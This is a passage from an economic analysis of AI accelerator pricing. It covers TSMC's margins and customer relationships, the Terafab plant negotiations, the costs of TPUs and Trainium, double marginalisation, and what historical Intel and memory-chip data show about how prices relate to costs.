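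TSMC attributes its restraint to its long relationships with customers. TechSpot reported that in 2024 TSMC called its pricing "strategy-oriented rather than opportunity-oriented", and the company gave Park a similar answer in 2026. Restraint also makes commercial sense. A designer commits to a TSMC process years before the first chip ships, and after that it can't leave. If TSMC doubled its prices once designers were locked in, they would be slower to commit next time and have less reason to share the honest demand forecasts that TSMC needs to decide how many plants to build.

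The reported prices for 2027 fit this explanation well. Customers would pay a moderate increase on the volumes they had planned and a steep premium on late requests. *TSMC does not rule out price rises* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Huang, TSMC's finance chief, ruled out sudden "fourfold, fivefold" increases. But ruling out sudden increases limits how fast prices rise more than how high they eventually go. In early June, Wei told shareholders that he would keep prices stable, according to *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'* (Morales, 2026). Reports of the 2027 rises appeared less than three weeks later. By October, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) found that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more and more openly.

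Another proposed reason is that TSMC fears encouraging rivals. If Nvidia accounted for 77% of the four companies' spending on logic dies, it spent about $5.4 billion on them in 2025. A 10% price rise would then cost Nvidia an extra $540 million a year, which is probably too little to justify the risk of qualifying a second foundry. Doubling the price would cost it an extra $5.4 billion a year, enough to pay for a serious attempt to qualify one (own calculation).

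This reason is plausible but incomplete, because the shortage also drives customers away. A designer who can't get enough wafers from TSMC has reason to try Intel or Samsung whatever TSMC charges, and the rumours about Google and AMD appeared before the 2027 increases. Higher TSMC prices also may not help its rivals win orders. *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* (Li, 2026) describes a debate over whether Intel and others will now raise their own prices. If they do, customers would have no more reason to switch than before.

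The explanation with the least evidence is that TSMC limits its prices to avoid political attention. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips on an island that China claims, so it has good reason not to anger the US government. But Samsung and SK Hynix are also politically prominent, and their operating margins still reached at least 70% in 2026. TSMC's finance chief, Huang, has denied that geopolitical pressure is behind the company's expansion abroad (Kwon, 2026, *TSMC does not rule out raising chip prices as inflation lifts costs*), though he would be unlikely to admit it if it were.

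Nikhs takes the more cynical view that every quarter of shortage deepens customers' dependence and lets TSMC lock them into longer agreements. That may be an effect of the shortage, but it is less convincing as a motive. A seller prolonging a shortage for profit would probably charge shortage prices, as the memory makers do, and would be unlikely to try to increase its packaging capacity nearly sixfold in two years.

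TSMC's long relationships with its customers are the main reason it doesn't charge more. Because of them, its current margin understates its market power. TSMC could triple the price of Blackwell wafers and still leave Nvidia with a 75% margin on the chip.

### Terafab

A large enough buyer might try to escape this dependence by building its own plant. Through the Terafab project, Elon Musk's companies, including Tesla and SpaceX, aim to secure chips for cars, humanoid robots and AI data centres in space. Intel announced in April 2026 that it would join, and the project's team reportedly asked Samsung for help (Park, 2026, *TSMC chairman draws a line with Musk over running Terafab*).

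TSMC confirmed in October that it was in talks too. Wei said he was open to different forms of ownership, but TSMC would have to operate the plant. About a week earlier, Musk had said his own companies would build and run Terafab and TSMC could sublet part of it. He wants to modify standard machines to produce more wafers, and to design new ones wherever there is a bottleneck in production.

A foundry's advantage lies largely in know-how that it can't patent or easily write down, so it matters who runs the plant. Park reports that people in the industry worry a customer who learned this know-how could become a competitor, though Wei did not give that as his reason.

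Ownership of the plant is easier for TSMC to give up. If Musk's companies paid for the building and machines, they would bear the depreciation, and most of the loss if demand fell. TSMC could earn less on each wafer than it does in its own plants and still do well, because it would have much less money at risk.

*Musk could let TSMC run Terafab after all, according to Digitimes* (Seyfferth, 2026) relayed a report in early November that Musk was softening his position and might let TSMC build and operate Terafab. TSMC has meanwhile filed plans for its own $22.6 billion site one county away. The site would start production in 2031, according to *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026).

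A Terafab run by TSMC could give Musk's companies capacity that no other customer can outbid them for. They would still depend on TSMC's process and engineers, and have to negotiate the price of both.

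## What would an accelerator cost without these margins?

A B200 that sells for about $35,000 costs Nvidia $6,400 to build. Without the suppliers' margins, it would cost about $2,800, or 8% of the sale price (own calculation, 2025 inputs). Nobody can buy an accelerator at either figure, though Google and Amazon come closest. They avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips, but still pay TSMC, the memory makers and the companies that help with the design.

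### What Google pays for a TPU

Google decides on a TPU's overall design. Broadcom, a US chip company, works out the physical layout, places the orders with TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Google does not publish what it pays. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data estimates the price by adding up the cost of the dies, memory, packaging and other parts, much as for the B200, and then adding Broadcom's margin.

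| TPU version | Manufacturing cost | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

Epoch AI puts Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at around 60%, with a plausible range of 50–65%. Broadcom does not report the figure, so the estimate relies on analysts and on hints from managers. In early 2024 chief executive Hock Tan said custom chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, which were then about 75%. During 2025 Broadcom repeatedly said the chips earned less than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. On an earnings call in early 2026, Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that the margin was only 45–50%.

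A 60% margin means a price 2.5 times the cost, less than half of Nvidia's multiple on the B200. At Nvidia's 82% margin, Google would pay about $28,000 for a TPU v7 instead of $12,000 (own calculation, 2025 inputs).

One research firm has put the v7's price at $8,000. Given Epoch AI's figure for the manufacturing cost, that would leave Broadcom a margin of 37%, well below every other estimate of its margin. The news site The Information reported a price of $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000, which are more consistent with the other margin estimates.

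Google spent roughly $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. At a 60% margin, about $4.8 billion of that paid for manufacturing and the other $7.2 billion was Broadcom's gross profit. At Nvidia's margin, the same chips would have cost Google nearly $27 billion (own calculation, 2025 inputs).

### Amazon's cheaper partners

Amazon owns a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and does more of the work itself. Each Trainium2 accelerator costs Amazon about $4,000, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Epoch AI uses. That figure includes whatever Amazon's design partners charge.

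Those partners are Marvell, which designed Trainium2 with Annapurna, and the Taiwanese company Alchip, which does the physical design of Trainium3. Neither publishes a margin on Trainium. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, say only that the two earn much less from it than Broadcom does from its custom chips.

The purchasing arrangements help explain why. Trainium3 comes in two versions. Alchip buys the components for one version from TSMC. For the other, which will make up most of the volume, Annapurna owns the masks and buys the components directly, so Alchip can still charge for its design work but has no components to mark up.

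This matters most when component prices rise. If memory goes up by $5 per gigabyte, an accelerator with 192 GB, such as the TPU v7, costs an extra $960 for a company that buys its own memory and an extra $2,400 for one that buys through a partner with a fixed 60% margin (own calculation). Broadcom and Google may well have agreed to treat memory differently, but neither has said so.

### Performance for the money

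Epoch AI measures the speed of accelerators in H100-equivalents, based on their specifications. Dividing an accelerator's price and its manufacturing cost by that speed separates the effect of the margin from that of the engineering.

| Accelerator | Price to the buyer | Speed (H100 = 1) | Price per H100-equivalent | Manufacturing cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 | $1,900 |
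| TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,100 | $2,200 |
| Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 | Not known |
| B200 | $35,000 | 2.53 | $13,900 | $2,500 |

The last two columns are own calculations from 2025 inputs.

Per unit of computing speed, a TPU v7 costs the buyer 63% less than a B200 but is only about 14% cheaper to manufacture. Most of the saving therefore comes from Broadcom charging a smaller markup than Nvidia. The TPU v6e has a larger cost advantage because it has only two stacks of memory, compared with eight on a B200, but this also makes it harder to use for large models.

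Specifications are an imperfect guide to how much work a chip does. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, ran the same language model on several accelerators and divided its output by the estimated hourly cost of each, including the rest of the server. When each user received 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, a million tokens cost $0.181 on the TPU v7, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. The TPU was 19% cheaper per token than the B200, a much smaller gap than the difference in chip prices suggests.

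At a slower 20 tokens a second, the TPU produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. These results use the external cost, which is the cost to an outside buyer and includes the seller's margin. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts Google's internal cost at $1.03 per chip-hour. At that cost, the TPU produced 77% more tokens per dollar.

The test results imply an external cost of about $1.21 an hour for the TPU and $1.73 for the B200 (own calculation, September 2026 inputs). The TPU itself costs Google about a third as much as a B200, but running it costs about 60% as much per hour, because avoiding Nvidia's margin barely lowers the cost of electricity or buildings.

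The test conditions also suited the TPU. All the chips used 8-bit numbers, but Nvidia's were still ahead with 4-bit numbers, which the TPU v7 does not support directly and which somewhat lower the quality of the model's answers. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks also did about 30% better per dollar at medium response times when some chips processed prompts and others generated answers. The TPU software available to outside customers could not yet do this efficiently.

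Trainium2 is a clearer example of a cheap chip that can be an expensive way to train a model. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that Nvidia's GB200 systems cost materially less per unit of useful training compute, while Trainium2 was highly competitive in cost per token and per unit of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. This comparison covers the whole system, which probably explains why it disagrees with the table above. Matching the computing speed of one B200 takes nearly four Trainium2 chips, each with its own share of boards, cables and networking. Based on the power ratings in Epoch AI's data, those chips together also use about 56% more electricity than the B200 (own calculation).

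### How many chips repay the design cost

A company that makes its own chip has to pay for the design up front, and needs enough volume to earn the money back.

Public figures for the design cost are poor. Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs* cites press estimates of about $500 million for a first chip, and says the total could be two to five times that after testing, production and deployment. It calculates that OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, could repay the $500 million in 24 days by halving a $15 billion annual bill for running models.

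That is too optimistic because it assumes that all of OpenAI's work moves to the new chip at once and that the halving of cost seen in early tests holds in daily use. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom makes a similar claim of half the cost of a GPU, but Broadcom sells the chip and so has an interest in the claim.

Counting chips gives a more useful answer:

break-even number = fixed cost / (Nvidia's price × relative performance − cost of the in-house chip)

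Relative performance is how much work the in-house chip does compared with Nvidia's. The table uses a B200 at $35,000 and an in-house chip that costs $12,000, like the TPU v7. The fixed cost is $500 million for design alone, $2.5 billion at the top of Live in the Future's range, or $4 billion with software added. The $1.5 billion for software is an invented figure that assumes 1,000 engineers for three years at $500,000 a year each.

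| | $500 million | $2.5 billion | $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house chip does 92% of a B200's work | 25,000 chips | 120,000 | 200,000 |
| Same, with Nvidia 30% cheaper | 47,000 | 240,000 | 380,000 |
| In-house chip does 50% of a B200's work | 91,000 | 450,000 | 730,000 |
| Same, with Nvidia 30% cheaper | 2 million | 10 million | 16 million |

(Own calculation, 2025 inputs.)

The first row uses the TPU v7's rated speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component data estimates that about 310,000 TPU v7s shipped in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, Google would recover even the $4 billion in about two months.

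The 30% discount is realistic for a very large customer. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before using any TPUs, because Nvidia wanted to keep it as a customer.

Performance matters more than the design fee. An in-house chip that does half the work of a B200 saves $5,500 if Nvidia charges its full price, but only $250 if Nvidia offers the discount. Much of the performance depends on software. Ibarra and colleagues report that preparing the TPU v7 to run its first outside model took hundreds of engineering hours, and that one change to how the chips combine their results raised output by 4–14% in one set of tests. Google can spread work like this over far more chips than a company with 50,000 can.

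Amazon had deployed about 1.4 million Trainium2s by early 2026. On paper, each replaces about $9,300 worth of B200s and saves $5,300, so Amazon would need about 750,000 of them to recover $4 billion (own calculation, 2025 inputs). The true number is higher, because the extra servers and electricity offset some of the saving.

Some designs also fail. Meta cancelled a training chip called Olympus, according to Live in the Future, and Marvell lost the Trainium3 work after taking too long over Trainium2. If half of a company's designs never reach production, sales of each successful design have to cover the fixed costs of two.

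### Removing the suppliers' margins too

Even Amazon pays the margins of TSMC and the memory makers. Subtracting each supplier's gross margin from Epoch AI's figure for its part of the chip gives an estimate of a B200's resource cost. The margins have to be from 2025, like the prices.

TSMC's gross margin that year was 59.9%, and 50% is a reasonable guess for its less profitable packaging business.

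The margin on memory is harder to estimate because no supplier publishes one for HBM. SK Hynix's operating margin was about 47% in the third quarter of 2025, which implies a higher gross margin, and HBM was still the more profitable use of a wafer at the time. Together, these suggest a gross margin of roughly 60% on HBM. The production cost of about $7 per gigabyte estimated earlier for 2026 would give a margin of 53% at the 2025 price of $15, slightly lower but within the range below. The 25% margin on the other parts is a guess.

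| Item | Nvidia pays | Supplier's gross margin | Resource cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 60% (50–70%) | $1,160 ($870–1,450) |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 50% (40–60%) | $550 ($440–660) |
| Losses from failed packages | $1,000 | 60% (as for memory and dies) | $400 ($310–490) |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 60% (55–65%) | $360 ($320–410) |
| Other parts | $500 | 25% (10–40%) | $380 ($300–450) |
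| Total | $6,400 | 56% | $2,800 ($2,200–3,500) |

(Own calculation, 2025 inputs.)

The range widens to between $2,000 and $3,900 after including the uncertainty in the $6,400 itself. That is 6–11% of a $35,000 price.

By the central estimates, the $35,000 price consists of $28,600 of gross profit for Nvidia, $3,600 of gross profit for its direct suppliers and $2,800 of resources. Nvidia's gross profit is about eight times that of its direct suppliers combined, so cutting Nvidia's margin would lower the price far more than cutting the suppliers' margins.

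Applying 2026 margins to 2025 prices would understate the resource cost. Micron's gross margin later reached 87% because memory prices rose, not because production costs fell. Using that margin with 2025 prices would give a resource cost of about $1,900. Doubling the price of a B200's memory would raise the accelerator's manufacturing cost but leave its resource cost at about $2,800.

No company could sell accelerators at $2,800 for long. The figure includes depreciation, so it covers the past cost of plants and machines, but it leaves investors no return on that money and excludes research spending at every company in the chain.

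A sustainable price is therefore much higher. If the suppliers and the designer each needed, say, a 40% gross margin to cover research, overheads and a normal return on capital, the accelerator would sell for about $7,900, less than a quarter of $35,000. The designer would keep about $3,200 of that, somewhat more than the $2,000–2,200 per accelerator that Nvidia spends on development. With 50% margins, the price would be about $11,400 (own calculation, 2025 inputs with invented margins).

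Removing the profits of companies earlier in the supply chain would lower the $2,800 further, but too little information is public to say by how much.

### Double marginalisation

When two companies in a supply chain both have market power and set prices separately, buyers can pay more than a single merged company would charge. The two companies also earn less in total than the merged one would. Economists call this double marginalisation.

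In a hypothetical market, buyers would want 44,000 accelerators if they were free, and 1,000 fewer for every $1,000 added to the price. Each accelerator takes $4,000 of resources to make. One company makes the parts, and another designs and sells the finished chip, which adds no further cost.

In a market like this, a company earns the most by setting its price halfway between its cost and $44,000, the price at which nobody buys. A merged company has a cost of $4,000, so it charges $24,000. If the companies are separate, the parts supplier also charges $24,000, which becomes the designer's cost, so the designer's best price is $34,000.

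| | Merged company | Separate companies |
|---|---|---|
| Price of parts | – | $24,000 |
| Price to buyers | $24,000 | $34,000 |
| Accelerators sold | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Supplier's profit | – | $200 million |
| Designer's profit | – | $100 million |
| Total profit | $400 million | $300 million |

The separate companies do worse because the designer has no reason to care about the supplier's profit. If the designer cut its price and sold one more accelerator, the supplier would earn $20,000, but the designer would receive none of it.

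The companies could fix this without merging. The supplier could sell parts at their $4,000 cost and charge the designer a single fee of $250 million. The designer would then choose the merged company's price of $24,000 and earn $400 million before the fee. After the fee, each company would earn $50 million more than before, and buyers would save $10,000 on each accelerator.

A commitment to buy a fixed quantity can also keep the double markup from reducing sales. If the designer has promised to pay for 20,000 sets of parts, leaving half of them unused saves it nothing, so it does best by selling all 20,000 accelerators, again at $24,000 each. The two companies still have to agree in the contract on how to divide the $400 million, so the supplier may keep a large margin.

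The long-term contracts that commit memory customers to fixed volumes have some of these features. Multiplying the margins in a supply chain therefore correctly shows who receives the money, but it is a poor estimate of how far the price would fall if the companies merged.

When Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, it adds its own margin to Broadcom's. Patel and colleagues estimated in *TPUv7* that a TPU v7 cost Google 44% less to own and run than a GB200, but that an outside customer such as Anthropic would save up to 30%. Google's margin therefore added at least 25% to the hourly cost (own calculation, 2025 inputs). If Anthropic could rent any number of TPUs at that rate, it might rent fewer than would be best for the three companies together.

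But Anthropic agreed to take about a million chips. It is renting 600,000 from Google and buying the other 400,000 from Broadcom in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Fixing the volume in advance removes much of the problem, although Google and Broadcom both still earn a margin.

Double marginalisation also matters less during a shortage. If the supplier in the example could make parts for only 10,000 accelerators, even a merged company would charge $34,000, because buyers want exactly 10,000 at that price.

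## What did earlier chips show about prices and costs?

Researchers can estimate the cost of a B200 part by part because analysts follow its supply chain closely. For most earlier chips, they have only prices. Studies of Intel's processors and of memory chips show that prices can move far from costs and can mislead about them in either direction.

### Inferring a cost from a price

The simplest method assumes that price and cost fall together. It is common in work on experience curves. An experience curve shows how much a product's unit cost falls each time the total number ever made doubles. The consulting firm BCG (Boston Consulting Group) traces the idea to an analysis it did for a semiconductor manufacturer in 1966, and puts the typical fall at 20–30% after inflation. The usual formula is:

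cost = a × Q^(−b)

Here Q is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is the slope. Each doubling of Q lowers the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), which is about 20% if b is 0.32.

The IEA, which advises governments on energy, points out that most published curves use prices because costs are hard to measure. A curve fitted to prices gives the right slope only if the ratio of price to cost stays constant. The IEA expects this ratio to stay constant in a stable market where producers earn a steady return.

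For years, the standard figure was that semiconductor costs fell 28% each time total output doubled. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) traced this figure to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 US Commerce Department report. The department had compared average prices with total output from 1964 to 1975, using numbers from a Morgan Stanley newsletter. Economists then used this price data in trade models as if it described costs.

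Engineering data offer a way to avoid prices altogether. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, uses this identity:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of working silicon × silicon area per transistor

Each new generation of manufacturing equipment roughly halved the area per transistor. If the processing cost per area stays constant, a new generation every three years lowers the cost per transistor by 21% a year, and one every two years lowers it by 29%. But Intel's published figures imply that its area per transistor shrank by only 38% per generation in the 2000s and early 2010s. At that rate, a two-year cycle lowers the cost by 21% a year (own calculation). This method excludes markups, but the result depends heavily on assumptions about wafers.

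### Intel's processors in the 1990s

*Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2005) uses a rarer kind of evidence, cost estimates for individual Intel processors. MicroDesign Resources, a research firm, produced these estimates and also estimated Intel's prices and shipments. The costs include labour, materials and depreciation but exclude research and chip design, so they cover roughly what manufacturing cost covers for the B200.

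Aizcorbe split the change in Intel's prices into three parts:

change in price index = change in cost per chip + change in markup − change in quality

The price index follows each processor while it is on sale. When a new processor arrives, the index treats the gap between its price and the old one's as a difference in quality. Suppose an old processor's price has fallen from $800 to $200 by the time a faster one appears at $800. Someone who always buys the newest model pays the same as before, but the index has fallen by 75%.

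The table gives each part's contribution to the index, in percentage points per quarter.

| | 1993–95 | 1996–99 | 1993–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better quality | −16.8 | −26.0 | −22.3 |
| Cost per chip | +5.5 | +2.5 | +3.7 |
| Markup | −5.8 | −5.8 | −5.8 |
| Price index | −17.1 | −29.3 | −24.4 |

Intel's cost per chip rose, even though each family of processors became cheaper to produce with practice. The last Pentium I cost less than half as much to make as the first, but the first Pentium II cost more than twice as much as the last Pentium I. Buyers got a much better chip for roughly the same money, so cost relative to quality still fell by about 18.6% a quarter. The price index fell by 24.4%, about a third faster (own calculation).

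The rest of the decline came from a fall in Intel's markup. Its revenue from processors was 8.5 times their manufacturing cost in 1993 and 3.7 times in 1999, so its margin fell from 88% to 73%. Aizcorbe attributes the smaller markup to stronger competition and weak demand for personal computers. The markup fell equally fast in both halves of the period, so its fall cannot explain why prices fell faster after 1995.

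Aizcorbe's estimate of how much the markup contributed to the fall in prices may be somewhat too high. Dividing Intel's total revenue by its total manufacturing cost gives a markup that fell by only about 3.4% a quarter (own calculation). This need not match Aizcorbe's figure, which is a sales-weighted average of the markups on individual chips. On either figure, better chips explain most of the fall in prices.

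A single processor's price was almost useless as a guide to its cost. A typical model started at $750–1,000 and ended near $100, while its cost in mature production was between $50 and $100. Even if early defects had pushed the cost up to $200, fixing them would explain only a small part of the price cut. Intel also cut fast and slow processors from the same wafer, sorted them by testing, and charged more for the fast ones, although both cost the same to make.

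### Markups before and after 2001

Intel's accounts for processors and Micron's for memory allow a similar split over a longer period. Here, cost means all operating costs, including research, divided by the number of transistors sold. The table gives average changes per year.

| | Price at constant quality | Markup | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1988–94 | −30.0% | +2.8% | −32.1% |
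| Intel, 1994–2001 | −63.1% | −5.3% | −34.7% |
| Intel, 2001–04 | −40.5% | +11.2% | −25.5% |
| Micron, 1990–95 | −14.9% | +14.5% | −24.6% |
| Micron, 1995–2001 | −53.6% | −14.7% | −45.0% |
| Micron, 2001–04 | −11.1% | +10.9% | −24.8% |

(Price also reflects improvements other than the number of transistors, which were large for Intel after 1994.)

Micron's costs fell by about 25% a year in the early 1990s and again after 2001, but its prices fell by only 11–15% a year because its markup was rising. Between those periods, its prices fell faster than its costs. Memory makers had added a lot of capacity by 1995, and the glut eliminated the earlier increase in markups.

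Intel's prices fell much more slowly after 2001. Much of the change came from Intel's markup, which had dropped in the 2001 slump and then recovered, although the slower decline looked like a slowdown in chip technology. Intel's own figures for its most advanced high-volume processors show cost per transistor falling steadily by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005.

The markup's exact share of the slowdown is uncertain. The change in Intel's markup accounts for 16.5 percentage points of it when the periods before and after 2001 are compared. With the break at 2000, that change accounts for only five points, and slower cost reduction becomes the main cause. A markup that swings with the business cycle can make a trend look faster or slower, depending on the years chosen.

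### List prices that stopped falling

Intel's list prices later became less informative. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, collected those prices for desktop processors from 1999 to 2013. Intel cut prices within a year of release for every model introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those introduced from 2004 to 2009, and only about 20% of later ones.

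This distorted the official US producer price index, which compares each model's price with its own earlier price. If Intel leaves an old processor at $300 and introduces one twice as fast at $300, the index shows no change, even though performance per dollar has doubled.

Byrne and colleagues instead compared different models, using scores from standard computing tests. For each pair of neighbouring years they fitted this equation:

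ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (second year)

The last term is 1 for prices from the second year and 0 for the first, so d measures how much the price of equal performance changed. The estimate uses only prices from each model's first four quarters on sale, because Intel might have been giving large customers secret discounts on older models, which nobody outside Intel could check. Without discounts, the older models were poor value and probably sold in small numbers, which is also a reason to leave them out.

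| Average change per year | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Adjusted for test performance | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Adjusted for technical features | −41% | −18% | −14% |

The bottom row replaces test scores with features such as clock speed, number of cores and memory. Using detailed features like these, Flamm finds that the price decline slowed markedly, and argues that the steady 42% decline is most likely a statistical artefact. A test score may capture what a buyer wants, but the price also depends on features that raise production costs, which the equation based on test scores leaves out.

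Byrne and colleagues reply that the index based on features implies no improvement in quality from 2010 to 2013, when test scores were still rising. This is a strong objection to their own version of that index, but it doesn't fully answer Flamm, because a poor set of features doesn't prove that test scores alone are enough to measure quality.

A simpler calculation, which avoids much of the dispute, suggests that the price per unit of performance fell by about 31% a year (own calculation). It combines a 29% annual rise in the average test performance of new processors from 2004 to 2013 with an 11% annual fall in their average list price from 2000 to 2013. The 42% figure is higher because buyers paid extra for speed. In most of the later years, a processor with 10% more performance sold for about 28% more, so the equation gives a performance gain more weight than a simple count of operations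 would. The 31% figure is better for measuring operations per dollar.

These measures show that a flat list price can hide rapid progress, but because they all track prices, they cannot separate Intel's costs from its markup.

### Memory chips and an assumption about competition

Irwin and Klenow used a theory of competition to infer costs from quarterly prices and shipments, because they had no cost data from any company. Their data covered seven generations of memory chips sold by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992.

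The theory is Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and all of them sell at the same market price. A firm that makes more chips pushes the price down a little. The larger its market share, the more this hurts its own revenue, so a large firm holds back and keeps a higher margin. In the simplest case:

marginal cost = price × (1 − market share / demand elasticity)

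Irwin and Klenow used a demand elasticity of 1.8, taken from earlier estimates, which means that sales rise by 1.8% when the price falls by 1%. With that elasticity, a firm that is alone in the market charges 2.25 times its cost, while one of ten equal firms charges 1.06 times its cost. The price would fall by 53% as nine equal rivals entered the market, even if no firm's costs changed (own calculation). Anyone who fitted a learning curve to prices would mistake that entire fall for learning.

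Making a chip today gives the firm practice that lowers its later costs, so Irwin and Klenow also subtract the value of those savings from the cost in the formula. A firm can sensibly sell below its current cost for a while if the practice is valuable enough.

Research on earlier chips found that costs fell by about 20% on average for each doubling of production experience. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

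Fitting a curve directly to prices gave similar rates, between 16% and 24%. Irwin and Klenow suggest that the rates are similar because two errors offset each other. Fitting to prices includes falling markups in the learning rate, which makes it too high. It also gives a rival's chips the same weight as a firm's own in that firm's learning, which makes the rate too low.

Their estimates for individual generations are sensitive to modeling assumptions. When they allowed costs to change steadily over time as well as with experience, the learning rate dropped to 1% for one generation and rose to 32% for another, though the average was still 18%. Siebert (2002) accounted for each firm selling several generations at once, and found less learning and tougher competition between firms.

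The method also assumes that firms can increase output if they want to. When plants are full, a firm's output no longer depends on its costs in the way the formula requires. Irwin and Klenow thought the assumption was reasonable because US industry figures showed semiconductor plants running at 43–78% of capacity.

### The price umbrella

When a market leader keeps its price high while its costs fall, the high price is called a price umbrella because it shelters rivals with higher costs. *The Experience Curve Reviewed* (Henderson, 1974), written for the Boston Consulting Group, describes this pattern using the examples of gas ranges and the plastic PVC.

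At first the price hardly moves while the leader's costs fall, so its margin widens. That margin attracts new firms, which start with high costs but grow quickly and learn to produce for less. Eventually one of them can make a profit at a much lower price, and it cuts its price to win customers. A recession that leaves factories idle can also set off the fall in price. The price then drops faster than any firm's costs until margins return to normal.

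In the example below, cost falls by 20% with every doubling throughout (own calculation with invented figures).

| Units made so far | Cost | Price | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 | $150 | 1.5 |
| 2 million | $80 | $143 | 1.8 |
| 4 million | $64 | $135 | 2.1 |
| 8 million | $51 | $129 | 2.5 |
| 16 million | $41 | $122 | 3.0 |
| 32 million | $33 | $69 | 2.1 |
| 64 million | $26 | $39 | 1.5 |

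The price falls by only 5% per doubling up to 16 million units, and by 43% per doubling after that. A curve fitted to prices from either phase gives a badly wrong slope for cost.

Forecasts based on those slopes are also wrong. Extending the 5% trend from 16 million units predicts a price of $110 at 64 million, nearly three times the actual $39. Extending the 43% trend from 64 million units for two more doublings predicts a price of $13, below the $17 the product would still cost to make. Only comparing the two ends, where the markup happens to be the same, gives the correct 20%.

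Henderson generalised from price charts, and not every product fits his pattern. He counted integrated circuits among the products whose prices had kept pace with costs. That was reasonable in 1974 but would not have described Intel or Micron later.

### What carries over to accelerators

Intel in the 1990s is the nearest precedent for Nvidia. Its markup (price divided by cost) was 8.5 in 1993, higher than Nvidia's markup of about 5.5 on a B200, but Intel ran its own factories and so didn't pay a foundry's margin. The B200's $35,000 price is 12.5 times its estimated resource cost of $2,800 (own calculation, 2025 inputs).

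Intel's markup fell by more than half in six years, but better chips still accounted for most of the fall in its prices. Performance per dollar has improved more slowly for accelerator buyers than it did for Intel's customers, so a similar fall in Nvidia's markup would account for a larger share of the measured improvement.

Irwin and Klenow's method would fail badly for accelerators. With an 86% market share and a demand elasticity of 1.8, the formula gives a margin of 48% and a cost of about $18,000 for a $35,000 B200, nearly three times the part-by-part estimate (own calculation, 2025 inputs). Unlike memory chips, accelerators are not interchangeable, and their demand elasticity may be quite different from 1.8. The method also requires that firms can expand output freely, but packaging and memory are too scarce for that.

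Like Intel's list prices, reported accelerator prices may be misleading. A reseller's price could stay flat while Nvidia's largest customers paid less or more.

The price umbrella applies only partly to accelerators. Nvidia's high margin has attracted rivals, as Henderson would expect, but they can't easily expand to undercut Nvidia because they need the same TSMC packaging and the same three memory suppliers. Growing quickly also gives them less of an advantage, because much of the experience in making accelerators builds up at TSMC, which can apply what it learns from Nvidia's orders to chips for AMD or Google.

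Spare capacity is therefore more likely than a cheaper rival to start a sudden fall in prices. Memory makers faced such a fall in the late 1990s, when prices dropped by more than half each year for six years. At the average rate of decline, Micron's markup shrank by about a quarter within two years.

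## Do AI chip prices understate the fall in cost, and by how much?

Intel's markup shrank in the 1990s, so its prices fell faster than its costs. Since 2022, Nvidia's markup has grown and then shrunk. Accelerator prices therefore understated the fall in cost when the H100 replaced the A100 and overstated it when the B200 replaced the H100.

### Price growth is cost growth plus markup growth

Price equals cost times markup, whether for a whole accelerator or for each unit of its speed. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

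growth in price = growth in cost + growth in markup

Adding the rates of change in cost and markup gives the exact rate of change in price when the rates are continuously compounded. For ordinary percentages over a year or more, the growth factors multiply instead. If cost per unit of speed falls by 40% while the markup rises by 20%, the price per unit of speed falls by 28%, because 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72.

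If the margin stays constant, price and cost fall at the same rate, however high the margin is. Suppose a chip costs $1,000 to make and sells for $10,000, and its equally fast successor costs $500 and sells for $5,000. The margin is 90% both times, and price and cost both halve. Using price as an estimate of cost would overstate the cost of each chip tenfold but give the correct rate of decline.

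If the seller instead made the same dollar profit on both chips, say $9,000, the price would fall only from $10,000 to $9,500 while the cost halved from $1,000 to $500.

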